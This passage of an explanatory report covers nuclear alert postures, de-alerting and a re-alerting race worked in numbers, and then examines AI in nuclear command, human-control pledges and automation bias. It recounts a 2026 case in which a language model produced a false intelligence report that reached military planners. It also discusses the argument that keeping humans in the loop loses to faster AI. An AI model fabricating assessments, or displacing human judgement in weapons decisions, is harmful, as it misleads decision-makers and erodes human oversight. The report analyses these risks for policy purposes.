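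Brown and Lewis propose that the president act alone, by changing the orders that the military uses to prepare its war plans. The president would stop requiring a prompt response and ask for options that assume American forces will hold back for days. Some missiles would stay on alert, but officers would train for a slow retaliation. In a crisis, the president would then have plans that did not depend on launching before enemy missiles hit.

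### Whether the alert force is safe already

In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (2015), Deaile and Mauroni, who worked at an Air Force research centre, reject the phrase "hair-trigger". They were answering a commission that Cartwright chaired for Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. They point out that only the president can order a launch, that two people must act at each step, and that encryption protects the orders. Bailey and Barish likewise argued that neither American nor Russian weapons could be fired by accident.

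These safeguards protect against rogue officers and faulty equipment, but not against a valid order that a president gives because of a false warning. Podvig notes that the command system would then work exactly as it would in a real attack, so nothing in it would stop the launch. Deaile and Mauroni reply that a president who has doubts can wait for clear evidence. But the more certain a president is to wait, the less the United States gains by keeping silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. The main remaining benefit would be the attacker's uncertainty, which Harold Brown valued in 1971.

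Karas (2001), in the Sandia National Laboratories study *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, argues that a false warning is most likely to start a war during a crisis, when governments might already have put their missiles back on alert. De-alerting would then protect mainly against errors in calm periods, when officers are already inclined to doubt an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) recommends removing rapid-launch options from the war plans as well, so there would be no reason to put the missiles back on alert.

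### Verification, deterrence and the temptation to strike

Bailey and Barish thought that most de-alerting measures would be impossible or nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors would have to watch the missiles constantly, and even then could not rule out a hidden stock of spare warheads. In a crisis, the host government might treat the inspectors as enemy agents. Blair and colleagues proposed using the random inspections that START I already allowed, and later adding electronic seals that would show by satellite whether anyone had replaced a missing part. These ideas might have worked for silos, but nobody had a good way to verify de-alerting on a submarine at sea.

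Karas looked for measures that both sides could verify and afford, that each could reverse as fast as the other, and that would not leave forces more vulnerable or disrupt the arms talks. He found none that convincingly met all these criteria. He added that how strictly to apply them depended on whether one worried more about weakening deterrence or about a mistaken launch.

Critics also feared that missiles that were slower to launch would tempt an enemy to strike first. This objection is most persuasive against removing warheads, because an enemy could destroy hundreds of them in a few storage sites with a few weapons. Pinning the switches leaves each warhead in its own silo, so an attacker would still have to hit every silo. Deaile and Mauroni estimated that destroying all 450 American silos and their 45 launch centres would take more than 500 weapons. They used the figure to defend keeping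 missiles on alert, but it applies almost as well to missiles that need several hours to launch.

Whether de-alerting weakens deterrence depends on what deterrence requires. Kristensen and McKinzie observe that advocates usually ask whether enough weapons would survive to punish an attacker, while opponents also want to destroy the enemy's remaining forces if a war begins. Missiles that take longer to launch would be much worse at destroying those forces. On punishing an attacker, Kristensen and McKinzie cite a Pentagon report that found even a Russian strike on the American leadership could not prevent retaliation against many important targets, mainly because of the American submarines at sea.

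Bailey and Barish worried that a launch order might not reach those submarines after an attack, and Deaile and Mauroni worried that an enemy might one day learn to find them. These concerns are reasons to invest in communications and to keep some missiles on land, but neither is a strong reason to keep the land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes.

### A re-alerting race in numbers

The objection that persuaded American governments is that both sides would hurry to restore their missiles in a crisis. The side that finished first might attack while the other was still unready. If both governments expected this, de-alerting could bring back the time pressure it was meant to remove.

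Suppose Red and Blue each have 100 silo missiles with their switches pinned open, and each can restore ten missiles an hour. Red starts first, and Blue notices and starts two hours later. At hour 4 Red has 40 missiles ready and Blue has 20. Assume that one warhead always destroys one silo, which favours the attacker, and that each side can see which of the other's missiles are ready.

If every missile carries three warheads, Red can destroy all 100 of Blue's silos by firing 34 missiles, and will have 66 left. Blue could save at most its 20 ready missiles by launching them on warning. Blue is also tempted to attack. Its 20 ready missiles carry 60 warheads, enough to destroy Red's 40 ready missiles and 20 others, which would leave Blue with 80 missiles and Red with 40. Both governments know that whoever fires first will come out far ahead.

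If every missile carries one warhead, Red can fire its 40 ready missiles and destroy 40 of Blue's. Each side then has 60 left, so Red has gained nothing. In general, if each missile carries w warheads and each warhead has a probability p of destroying a silo, one missile destroys w × p silos on average. Striking first improves the balance of missiles only if w × p is more than 1. If p is a more realistic 0.8, a missile with three warheads destroys 2.4 silos and a missile with one warhead destroys 0.8, so an attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up more missiles than it destroys.

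Suppose each side also has 100 warheads on submarines at sea, and each silo missile again carries three warheads. Red can still destroy every silo, but Blue can retaliate with 100 warheads whenever it chooses. Blue therefore doesn't need to join the race, even if its submarines take a day to prepare.

| Forces on each side | Red strikes at hour 4 | Blue's remaining forces | Blue's reason to hurry |
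|---|---|---|---|
| 100 silo missiles with three warheads each | Fires 34 missiles, destroys 100 | None, unless it launches on warning | Very strong |
| 100 silo missiles with one warhead each | Fires 40 missiles, destroys 40 | 60 missiles | Weak |
| 100 silo missiles with three warheads each, and 100 warheads at sea | Fires 34 missiles, destroys 100 | 100 warheads at sea | Weak, if orders can reach the submarines |

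The critics are therefore right about a country that depends on silo missiles with several warheads each. During the race, Blue would be worse off than if it kept all 100 missiles on constant alert and could at least try to launch them on warning. The submarines must also be at sea before the crisis starts. Kristensen and McKinzie describe a case in which Russia, while returning its missiles to alert, has a strong incentive to hit American submarine bases, where a few warheads could destroy many submarines.

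American forces are closer to the harmless cases, with many warheads at sea and, since the 2010s, one warhead on each silo missile. Russian forces have been closer to the dangerous case. In 1997 Russia usually had two submarines on patrol, and Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that more than 85 per cent of its alert warheads were on land-based missiles, most of them on two types of missile that carried several warheads each. Russia was then building at least eight new submarines, which would reduce the problem if enough of them stayed at sea. Until then the United States could make its own missiles slower to launch at little risk, while Russia had more reason to refuse to do the same.

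Kristensen and McKinzie add that the race is not unique to de-alerting. Both countries already plan to raise readiness in a crisis by sending more submarines to sea and loading more warheads, which the other side could mistake for preparation to attack. They believe de-alerted forces could be arranged so that neither country would ever gain by striking first. The calculation above supports this view, provided that both countries accept fewer warheads per missile and more submarines at sea.

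### Why presidents kept the alert

In May 2000 George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, called for removing as many weapons as possible from "high-alert, hair-trigger status". His administration's 2002 review of nuclear policy concluded that American forces were not on hair-trigger alert. Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia to take both countries' missiles off hair-trigger alert. The promise was on the White House website in early 2009 and disappeared within months. His administration's 2010 review kept the existing posture, because taking missiles off alert could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

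The Pentagon had prepared that answer in the 1990s. After Blair and others published their proposals, military advisers and the weapons laboratories produced a series of studies, most of them critical. In April 1999 Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many of the measures could not be verified and that the others might set off "a dangerous chain of events" in a crisis. When a new president asked for advice, the people who would have to carry out the change gave an objection that officials had been refining for years.

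Serving commanders had to defend the posture, whatever they thought of it. Cartwright defended it as head of Strategic Command and turned against it after he retired. Eugene Habiger, another former head of the command, also argued in retirement that neither technical problems nor the risks of re-alerting prevented de-alerting, and that the decision was political.

The race argument had not stopped the first President Bush. In 1989 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that putting nuclear weapons back on ships during a crisis could send an "exaggerated signal", but he carried out Bush's order to remove them in 1991. General Butler supported standing down the bombers, the Soviet Union was breaking apart, and the missiles Bush took off alert were old ones that he was going to scrap anyway. Bush's successors would have had to slow the launch of weapons that the military still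 wanted.

The political incentives also favoured keeping the missiles on high alert. A president who prevents a mistaken launch gets no credit, because nobody knows it would have happened, but a president who takes missiles off high alert would be blamed if a crisis later went badly. This is an inference about motives, but it fits the way both presidents retreated. Obama's 2013 guidance did tell the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, while keeping the ability to do it.

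### Alert forces in 2026

Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, the United States cut its silo force to about 400 Minuteman IIIs. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that 98 per cent of the force was ready to launch within five minutes of an order, and no president has announced a change since. Cook (2026) reports in *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* that the Air Force fired an unarmed Minuteman III from California on 17 November 2026. The missiles were designed to last ten years and have been in service for more than fifty.

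Their replacement, the Sentinel, will also sit in silos. The Air Force expects it in the early 2030s, after delays and rising costs forced a review of the programme (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). The Air Force may buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Fetter (2026), in *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, returns to his 2019 argument that building a new missile was unnecessary. New silos would keep the United States dependent for decades on the kind of weapon that first made launch on warning attractive.

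Russia's nuclear deterrence principles, published in June 2020, list reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Cynthia Roberts, a political scientist, writes in War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* that official documents had not included this condition before. She could not tell whether Moscow meant launch on warning or its older practice of launching while an attack is under way. The principles allow nuclear use once a launch is detected but do not commit Russia to firing before impact.

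A revised version, which President Putin approved in November 2024, kept this condition and added a new one, which covers reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. Many of these weapons can carry conventional warheads, and sensors cannot tell from a distance which kind they carry. A false or misread warning could therefore matter in more situations than before.

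China has moved furthest toward high alert. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie counted none of its warheads on alert, because it stored them apart from the missiles. It has since built more than 300 silos and launched warning satellites. The Pentagon's annual reports describe a developing "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which China would fire after detecting an attack but before the first warhead landed. The December 2025 edition estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has not announced a policy of launching on warning, so the Pentagon's assessment is based on American intelligence and on what China has built. Kristensen and McKinzie had warned that keeping missiles on alert against a smaller nuclear power could push that country to put its own on alert.

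Cartwright and Dvorkin had counted on New START as the framework for checking that both sides had given up launch on warning, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and has no replacement. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's end also removed the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. The Air Force kept the ability to put multiple warheads back on its Minuteman missiles, and doing so would make a race to re-alert more dangerous. Before Trump's November 2026 meeting with Putin and Xi Jinping, the White House said the talks would touch on nuclear limits.

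## AI in nuclear command today

The United States and Russia still keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes, so their leaders have very little time to judge a warning. Armed forces hope artificial intelligence (AI) will help officers and leaders use that time better. No government has announced that it will let a machine decide to launch, and seven nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. These promises do not settle how meaningful a human decision is when software has selected and assessed the evidence and drafted the options.

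### What is in use and what is planned

Computers have processed missile warnings since the Cold War. American early-warning systems now detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Newer proposals mostly involve machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules.

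In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Checking for broken sensors would not have caught the worst false alarms of 1979 and 1980 unless the software had also monitored the computers and message links behind the sensors.

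US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI. Its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help staff analyse large streams of data (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). That description could cover anything from maintenance records to intelligence on Russian missiles.

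John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal decision procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) called it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems instead. Both can be true because a headquarters can use AI for much of its daily work without connecting it to the system that carries launch orders.

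| Function | In use | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking launches | Semi-automated systems, with operators who interpret the results | Machine learning to remove false tracks |
| Checking a warning | Officers compare satellites with radars | Software that matches heat signatures and finds faulty sensors |
| Combining intelligence | AI helps Strategic Command's staff analyse data | Software that links satellite, radar and other reports |
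| Advising on a response | Human advisers and prepared options | Tools that draft options or estimate their damage |
| Choosing targets | AI helps identify targets in conventional war | Software that revises nuclear targets during a war |
| Authorising a launch | People | No known plan to use AI |

Some uses of AI carry little risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points to planning and to predicting when equipment will need repair, as long as people still make the critical decisions. Shanahan adds warhead design and the safety and security of weapons.

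AI Frontiers takes a sceptical view of the debate, arguing that militaries are spending billions on AI but not on using it for nuclear decisions. It adds that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. These are good reasons to doubt that any leader will soon hand over launch authority, but they have little bearing on the information that reaches the leader.

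The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan, and many other sensors and networks feed into them. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. An assessment from such a war could reach a president weighing nuclear use, perhaps without anyone in the room knowing that AI had shaped it.

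### What governments have promised

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from conventional weapons policy. In 2012 the Defense Department applied it to weapons that need "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can attack without the human's approval. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects the nuclear commitments, finds no agreed definition of "human in the loop" for AI in nuclear operations.

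The Biden administration made the broadest American commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, promising human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that come before a decision. A later president can replace the review because it is an executive policy document.

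Congress adopted a narrower version in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The section made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the need for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A statute is harder to undo than a policy review, but this one is a statement of policy and uses "should" rather than "shall". The quoted principle also applies after the president has decided, so it does not require a human to check the warning behind the decision.

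In May 2026 the Trump administration told the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The statement restored the reference to informing decisions but left out the 2022 wording about every critical action.

In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance, and their statement covers only the decision itself. China's white paper of November 2025 added that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems must stay under human control.

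In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it uses AI. Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a treaty review conference, with wording almost identical to that of the American posture review. France referred to that paper in its 2026 national report. Shanahan points out that the joint paper does not mention AI, so the three governments were restating an older principle. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control over nuclear decisions.

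Russia has said less about human control. Its 2026 report to the treaty's members stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by top political and military leaders. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that it regards human control as an important constraint on weapons with AI and holds the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. A semi-automatic system like Perimeter, with a few duty officers in a bunker, could arguably satisfy everything Russia has promised.

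The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not binding. Another resolution that year led to informal exchanges on military AI, which Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls inconclusive. The 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

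| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| American posture review, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | Executive policy |
| British, French and American paper, 2022 | The same | Political commitment |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
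| Russian national report, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" | National statement |
| UN Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command systems that include AI | Recommendation |

### A decision that satisfies the wording

Suppose a satellite detects heat from what could be several missile launches. One program removes the tracks it classifies as false and rates the rest as a probable attack. A second program searches intelligence reports for related activity and writes a summary, and a third ranks possible responses. An officer reads the summary and passes it on. With a few minutes left, the president approves the top-ranked option, and the launch crews turn their keys.

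People have informed the president, made the decision and carried it out, so this sequence clearly meets the narrower wording that Biden and Xi used, and arguably even the broad wording of 2022. But nobody has independently checked whether the missiles exist. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams similarly finds it unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on assessments produced by AI, or if AI has shortened the time available so much that people need it to keep up.

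Presidents already depended on machines and briefing officers during the Cold War, but the officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had direct lines from some of the sensors and could see that the satellites showed no launches. Software that combines all the evidence into one assessment would be useful in most situations, but it could remove that check if officers saw only the result. It would also be a single component that every report passes through, like NORAD's faulty computer.

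Better software might even make the problem harder to notice. If a system reported a false attack only once in a hundred years, and the chance of a surprise attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the chance that any given alarm was real would be 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9 per cent. If errors occurred at random, an officer who worked with the system for twenty years would have about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing a false alarm. Most officers would therefore learn to trust the system, although ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

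If officials in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1 in 100, however, an alarm from the same system would be about 98 per cent likely to be real. Trusting it would then be reasonable, as long as the officials' estimate was sound and did not depend on the same software. If AI had also produced the intelligence that persuaded them an attack was likely, a single error could both cause a false alarm and make them more willing to believe it.

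Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress. In a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he warned that the newest models increase this familiar risk. He thought the most serious danger might be AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than AI having authority over weapons.

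### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent case shows how this can happen outside nuclear command. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American armed forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources.

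Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The case shows that a false claim from a language model can get past an analyst and reach people who plan military operations. Biddle's title overstates the evidence, because the planned operation did not take place and boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to war.

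The incident is also a better guide to the near future than a scenario in which AI launches missiles. Nobody had connected the model to a weapon, and people made every decision. They had all the control that the official commitments require, but the false report still spread. People did stop the operation, and the ship moved slowly enough for them to check the report first. A president facing a missile warning would not have that time.

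### Whether AI gives leaders more time

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. In October 2024 he had said that AI provides "decision advantage". Supporters conclude that faster analysis leaves leaders more time to think.

A Cold War estimate by McDonnell Douglas allowed officers four minutes to assess a satellite warning. If software did this instantly, the president would gain those four minutes.

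| Attack | Time for the president, with officers assessing the warning | Time if software assessed it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, 18 minutes needed to launch (McDonnell Douglas) | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| ICBMs, 7 minutes needed to launch (RAND) | 17 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Washington, worst case of 1981 | Under half a minute | About half a minute |

Four minutes could matter a lot in the first case. In the submarine case, the warning and the order take up almost all the time, so AI would barely help. Even with AI, radar confirmation would come only between minutes 12 and 15, and a verdict before then would rest on one kind of sensor.

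AI could also improve decisions made in minutes. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares AI support with the present arrangement, in which a president has a handful of minutes and a few prepared options. A tool that could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several tailored options might let the president decide with more care. The article concedes that the decision might still be worse than one made with expert advisers and hours or days to think. This is the best argument for AI decision support, because the present arrangement is so poor. However, it depends on the tool's estimates being reliable, and there is no data from nuclear wars to test them against.

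Cotton also spoke of accelerating decisions, which means reaching them sooner, and of "decision advantage," which means deciding faster or better than an opponent. Neither is the same as having more time to decide, and if both sides gain the same advantage, neither side has more time than before. The extra minutes of warning that satellites provided during the Cold War also made launch on warning practical.

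In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, a specialist in security and technology, argue the opposite. They claim that today's AI can cause a nuclear war even while people nominally remain in charge, by speeding up escalation and giving leaders more information than they can digest. This can happen even when the information is accurate. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official misreads the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

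Slovic and Lin's main evidence concerns judgement, not speed. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

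| What participants saw | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Only the strike that would kill 100,000 | 31.6 per cent |
| Only the strike that would kill 2 million | 27.6 per cent |
| Both strikes side by side | 40 per cent for either strike, including 5.1 per cent for the larger one |

Support hardly changed when the number of deaths was twenty times higher. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, in which feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. When participants saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell sharply, but more people than before chose some nuclear strike because the smaller one looked moderate by comparison.

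The experiment did not involve AI, a deadline or anyone with authority over nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that AI takes time away from leaders or that they trust it too much. It does suggest that a program that adds a range of tailored options to a president's menu could make nuclear use more likely, even if every casualty estimate is accurate. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball raises a related concern that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions.

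AI could both lengthen and shorten the time leaders have to decide, at different stages of a crisis. After a missile launch, the flight time sets the deadline, and faster analysis can leave the president more of that time to decide. In the days before a launch, leaders have no such deadline, and their time depends on how quickly events move. Faster targeting and a constant flow of AI-written assessments could speed up those events and push a government into a confrontation it might have avoided. Four extra minutes after a warning help a president little if the same technology has already made an attack seem likely.

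AI could also add pressure by making weapons easier to find, including submarines, which let a government wait because they are likely to survive an attack. Shanahan considers tracking submarines and mobile missiles one of the most destabilising uses of AI, since a government that feared losing them would have more reason to strike first. If AI made these weapons vulnerable, countries that can now absorb an attack before responding would face the same deadline as a country that depends on missiles in silos. He concludes that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

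Nobody has measured how AI affects the time available in a nuclear crisis. The argument that it adds time rests on a real but small saving in one step, while the argument that it reduces time rests on inference from conventional war and human psychology. The danger of losing time is harder to estimate in minutes, but it applies to more situations, including the many crises in which nobody launches a missile.

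### Turning the principle into safeguards

*AI and Nuclear Command: Making Human Control Operational*, published in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, argues that human launch authority will be meaningful in a world with AI only if states make cooperative agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. Kimball's proposals are examples of what those safeguards might be.

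He wants nuclear-armed states to build what he calls firebreaks into their command systems. Any AI that assists early warning would remain physically disconnected from launch authority, so that no software fault could fire a weapon. States would also agree not to use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or revise those targets during a war. Military officials would report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practice.

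Physical separation is the simplest of these and would stop an automatic launch. It would not close the gap in the official wording, because a false assessment would still reach the president through people. The ban on AI targeting would help more, since it would keep software from drawing up the strike options. Shanahan addresses the same gap by proposing that analysts disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear planning. A reader who knows that a program wrote a report can at least ask for the original evidence.

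Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Although this change doesn't involve AI, it would do the most to give humans real control, because officers and leaders would have time to question a program's output. But it would face the same objections that have kept missiles on alert since the 1990s.

Other countries would find most of these promises hard to check. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show which program an officer consulted before briefing a president. Agreements would depend heavily on reporting and trust, and both are scarce now that New START has expired and the 2026 treaty review conference has ended without agreement.

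A government can conduct a fail-safe review without another government's consent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and meant to make nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new round that takes AI into account. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can adequately test a technology before it is used. She doubts these assumptions still hold.

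The reviewers' independence matters, as William Odom argued after the false alarms of 1980. A review of the whole system could also look for components shared by several sources of warning, which NORAD failed to do when it made repairs after the false alarm of November 1979. The main difficulty is that commercial companies develop most advanced AI and change it quickly. A review every few years could examine a model that the armed forces had already replaced, so reviewers would also need to examine each major update before officers began to rely on it.

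*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone. China, which has stayed out of treaties limiting its arsenal, has already accepted the principle of human control. The principle was easy to agree on, however, because neither Washington nor Beijing had to change anything it was doing. A rule that required either government to keep a useful AI program out of its warning centres or target planning would be much harder to agree on.

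## How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

The Cold War put two governments under pressure to decide quickly for decades, and military officials now argue that AI creates similar pressure in conventional war. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, told a defence forum, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He thought people could supervise an AI system but would lose if they tried to intervene, because the AI would act so much faster.

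| Case | Source of time pressure | What people proposed | What governments adopted | Who kept the decision | What relieved the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American advance authorisation | Bombers close to their targets, or a strike that cut off Washington | Let commanders act without an order | Conditional permission for senior commanders | The president, or a commander who could not reach him | Better warning and communications, backup command posts |
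| American launch before impact | Accurate missiles aimed at silos | Fire on a sensor report | An option in the war plan from 1979 | The president, with minutes to choose | Submarines, though planners kept the option |
| False alarms of 1979 and 1980 | Displays that showed an attack under way | Trust officers to catch errors | Error checks, and a comparison with sensor data before alerting crews | Duty officers | Direct sensor data, and bombers that could wait or turn back |
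| Soviet choice to wait | Less warning than the Americans had | Strike first, or ride out the attack | Ride-out, then launch from under attack | Political leaders | Hardened silos, many warheads, the preliminary command |
| Perimeter | A strike on the leadership | Fully automatic retaliation | A semi-automatic system | Probably duty officers, once leaders had activated it | The system itself, if leaders trusted it |
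| De-alerting | Missiles ready to launch within minutes | Make launches take hours or days | Bombers off alert, most modern missiles still on it | Presidents | Warheads at sea |
| AI in nuclear command | Minutes to judge a warning | Software that assesses attacks and drafts options | AI for data analysis, pledges of human control | Leaders | Survivable forces, as before |

As far as outsiders know, no case ended with a machine making the launch decision, although Vitalii Kataev's testimony about Perimeter leaves some doubt. The cases differ more in how much real choice the person making the decision had.

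The speed-pressure argument holds only if a side that waits loses its weapons, human judgement causes most of the delay, and removing people is the only remedy.

### Whether waiting loses the weapons

A country that waited to launch could lose its missiles in silos, because the enemy knew where they were and was learning to hit them. It would not have lost its submarines at sea by waiting, so a country with both risked losing only part of its force. Podvig's estimates suggest that in the 1970s even the silos were safer than American planners feared.

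The premise also requires an attack to be likely enough to plan for. An article in War on the Rocks criticised an American Nuclear Posture Review for treating a surprise attack as "assumed, or asserted, rather than proven". The review did not compare that danger with the risk of a mistaken launch, which a quicker response would increase. Anyone who wants software to respond to sudden attacks should likewise compare the danger of such an attack with the risk of a mistaken response.

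AI might make waiting more dangerous if it helped an enemy find submarines. In a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin writes that experts disagree about this risk. Some expect large numbers of cheap underwater drones to make submarines too easy to find. Others reply that few of the drones' sensors could detect a deeply submerged submarine, that the sensors have a short range, and that submarines patrol vast areas.

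Rough arithmetic supports the sceptics' view for the open ocean. If a drone can detect a submarine from 2 kilometres away, a thousand drones would cover about 12,600 square kilometres at any moment, or a quarter of one per cent of a search area of 5 million square kilometres. An attacker would also have to locate every enemy submarine at about the same time. But 13 of these drones in a line could watch a strait 50 kilometres wide, so submarines that must pass through narrow waters are in more danger.

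Former American officials disagree about whether submarines will stay hidden in the coming decades. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, was "profoundly worried" that the United States would be unable to hide vessels hundreds of feet long. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, did not think this was close, but said that even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the country deploys its forces. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that AI could also help submarines hide, for example by running underwater drones that imitate them. For now submarines are a good reason to wait, but governments are buying boats that must stay hidden for thirty years or more.

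### Whether human judgement is the main delay

In McDonnell Douglas's figures for a Soviet ICBM attack, human judgement took ten of the 30 minutes. With RAND's shorter launch time, it took 21. Judgement looks like a larger share of the delay in the second case because a quicker launch leaves the leaders more time, even though they are no slower.

Removing human judgement does not always save useful time. In the Joint Chiefs' 1981 worst case, a computer that decided instantly would have saved about half a minute.

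Conventional war is different because many people can review targets at once, whereas the decision to launch nuclear weapons falls to one president. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would have taken about 60 hours of work a day, or eight people on eight-hour shifts. Careful review of a bridge or a bunker is therefore mostly a question of staffing. More staff would not help with a hidden missile launcher that appears briefly, fires and moves. One military analysis called the resulting contest a "90-second war".

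Delay can also be useful. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 60 specialists to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), records one panellist's argument that slow responses help to calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels make governments act with more restraint. The Cuban missile crisis fits this view, because some of the most dangerous options came up in its first days and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

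### Whether removing people is the only remedy

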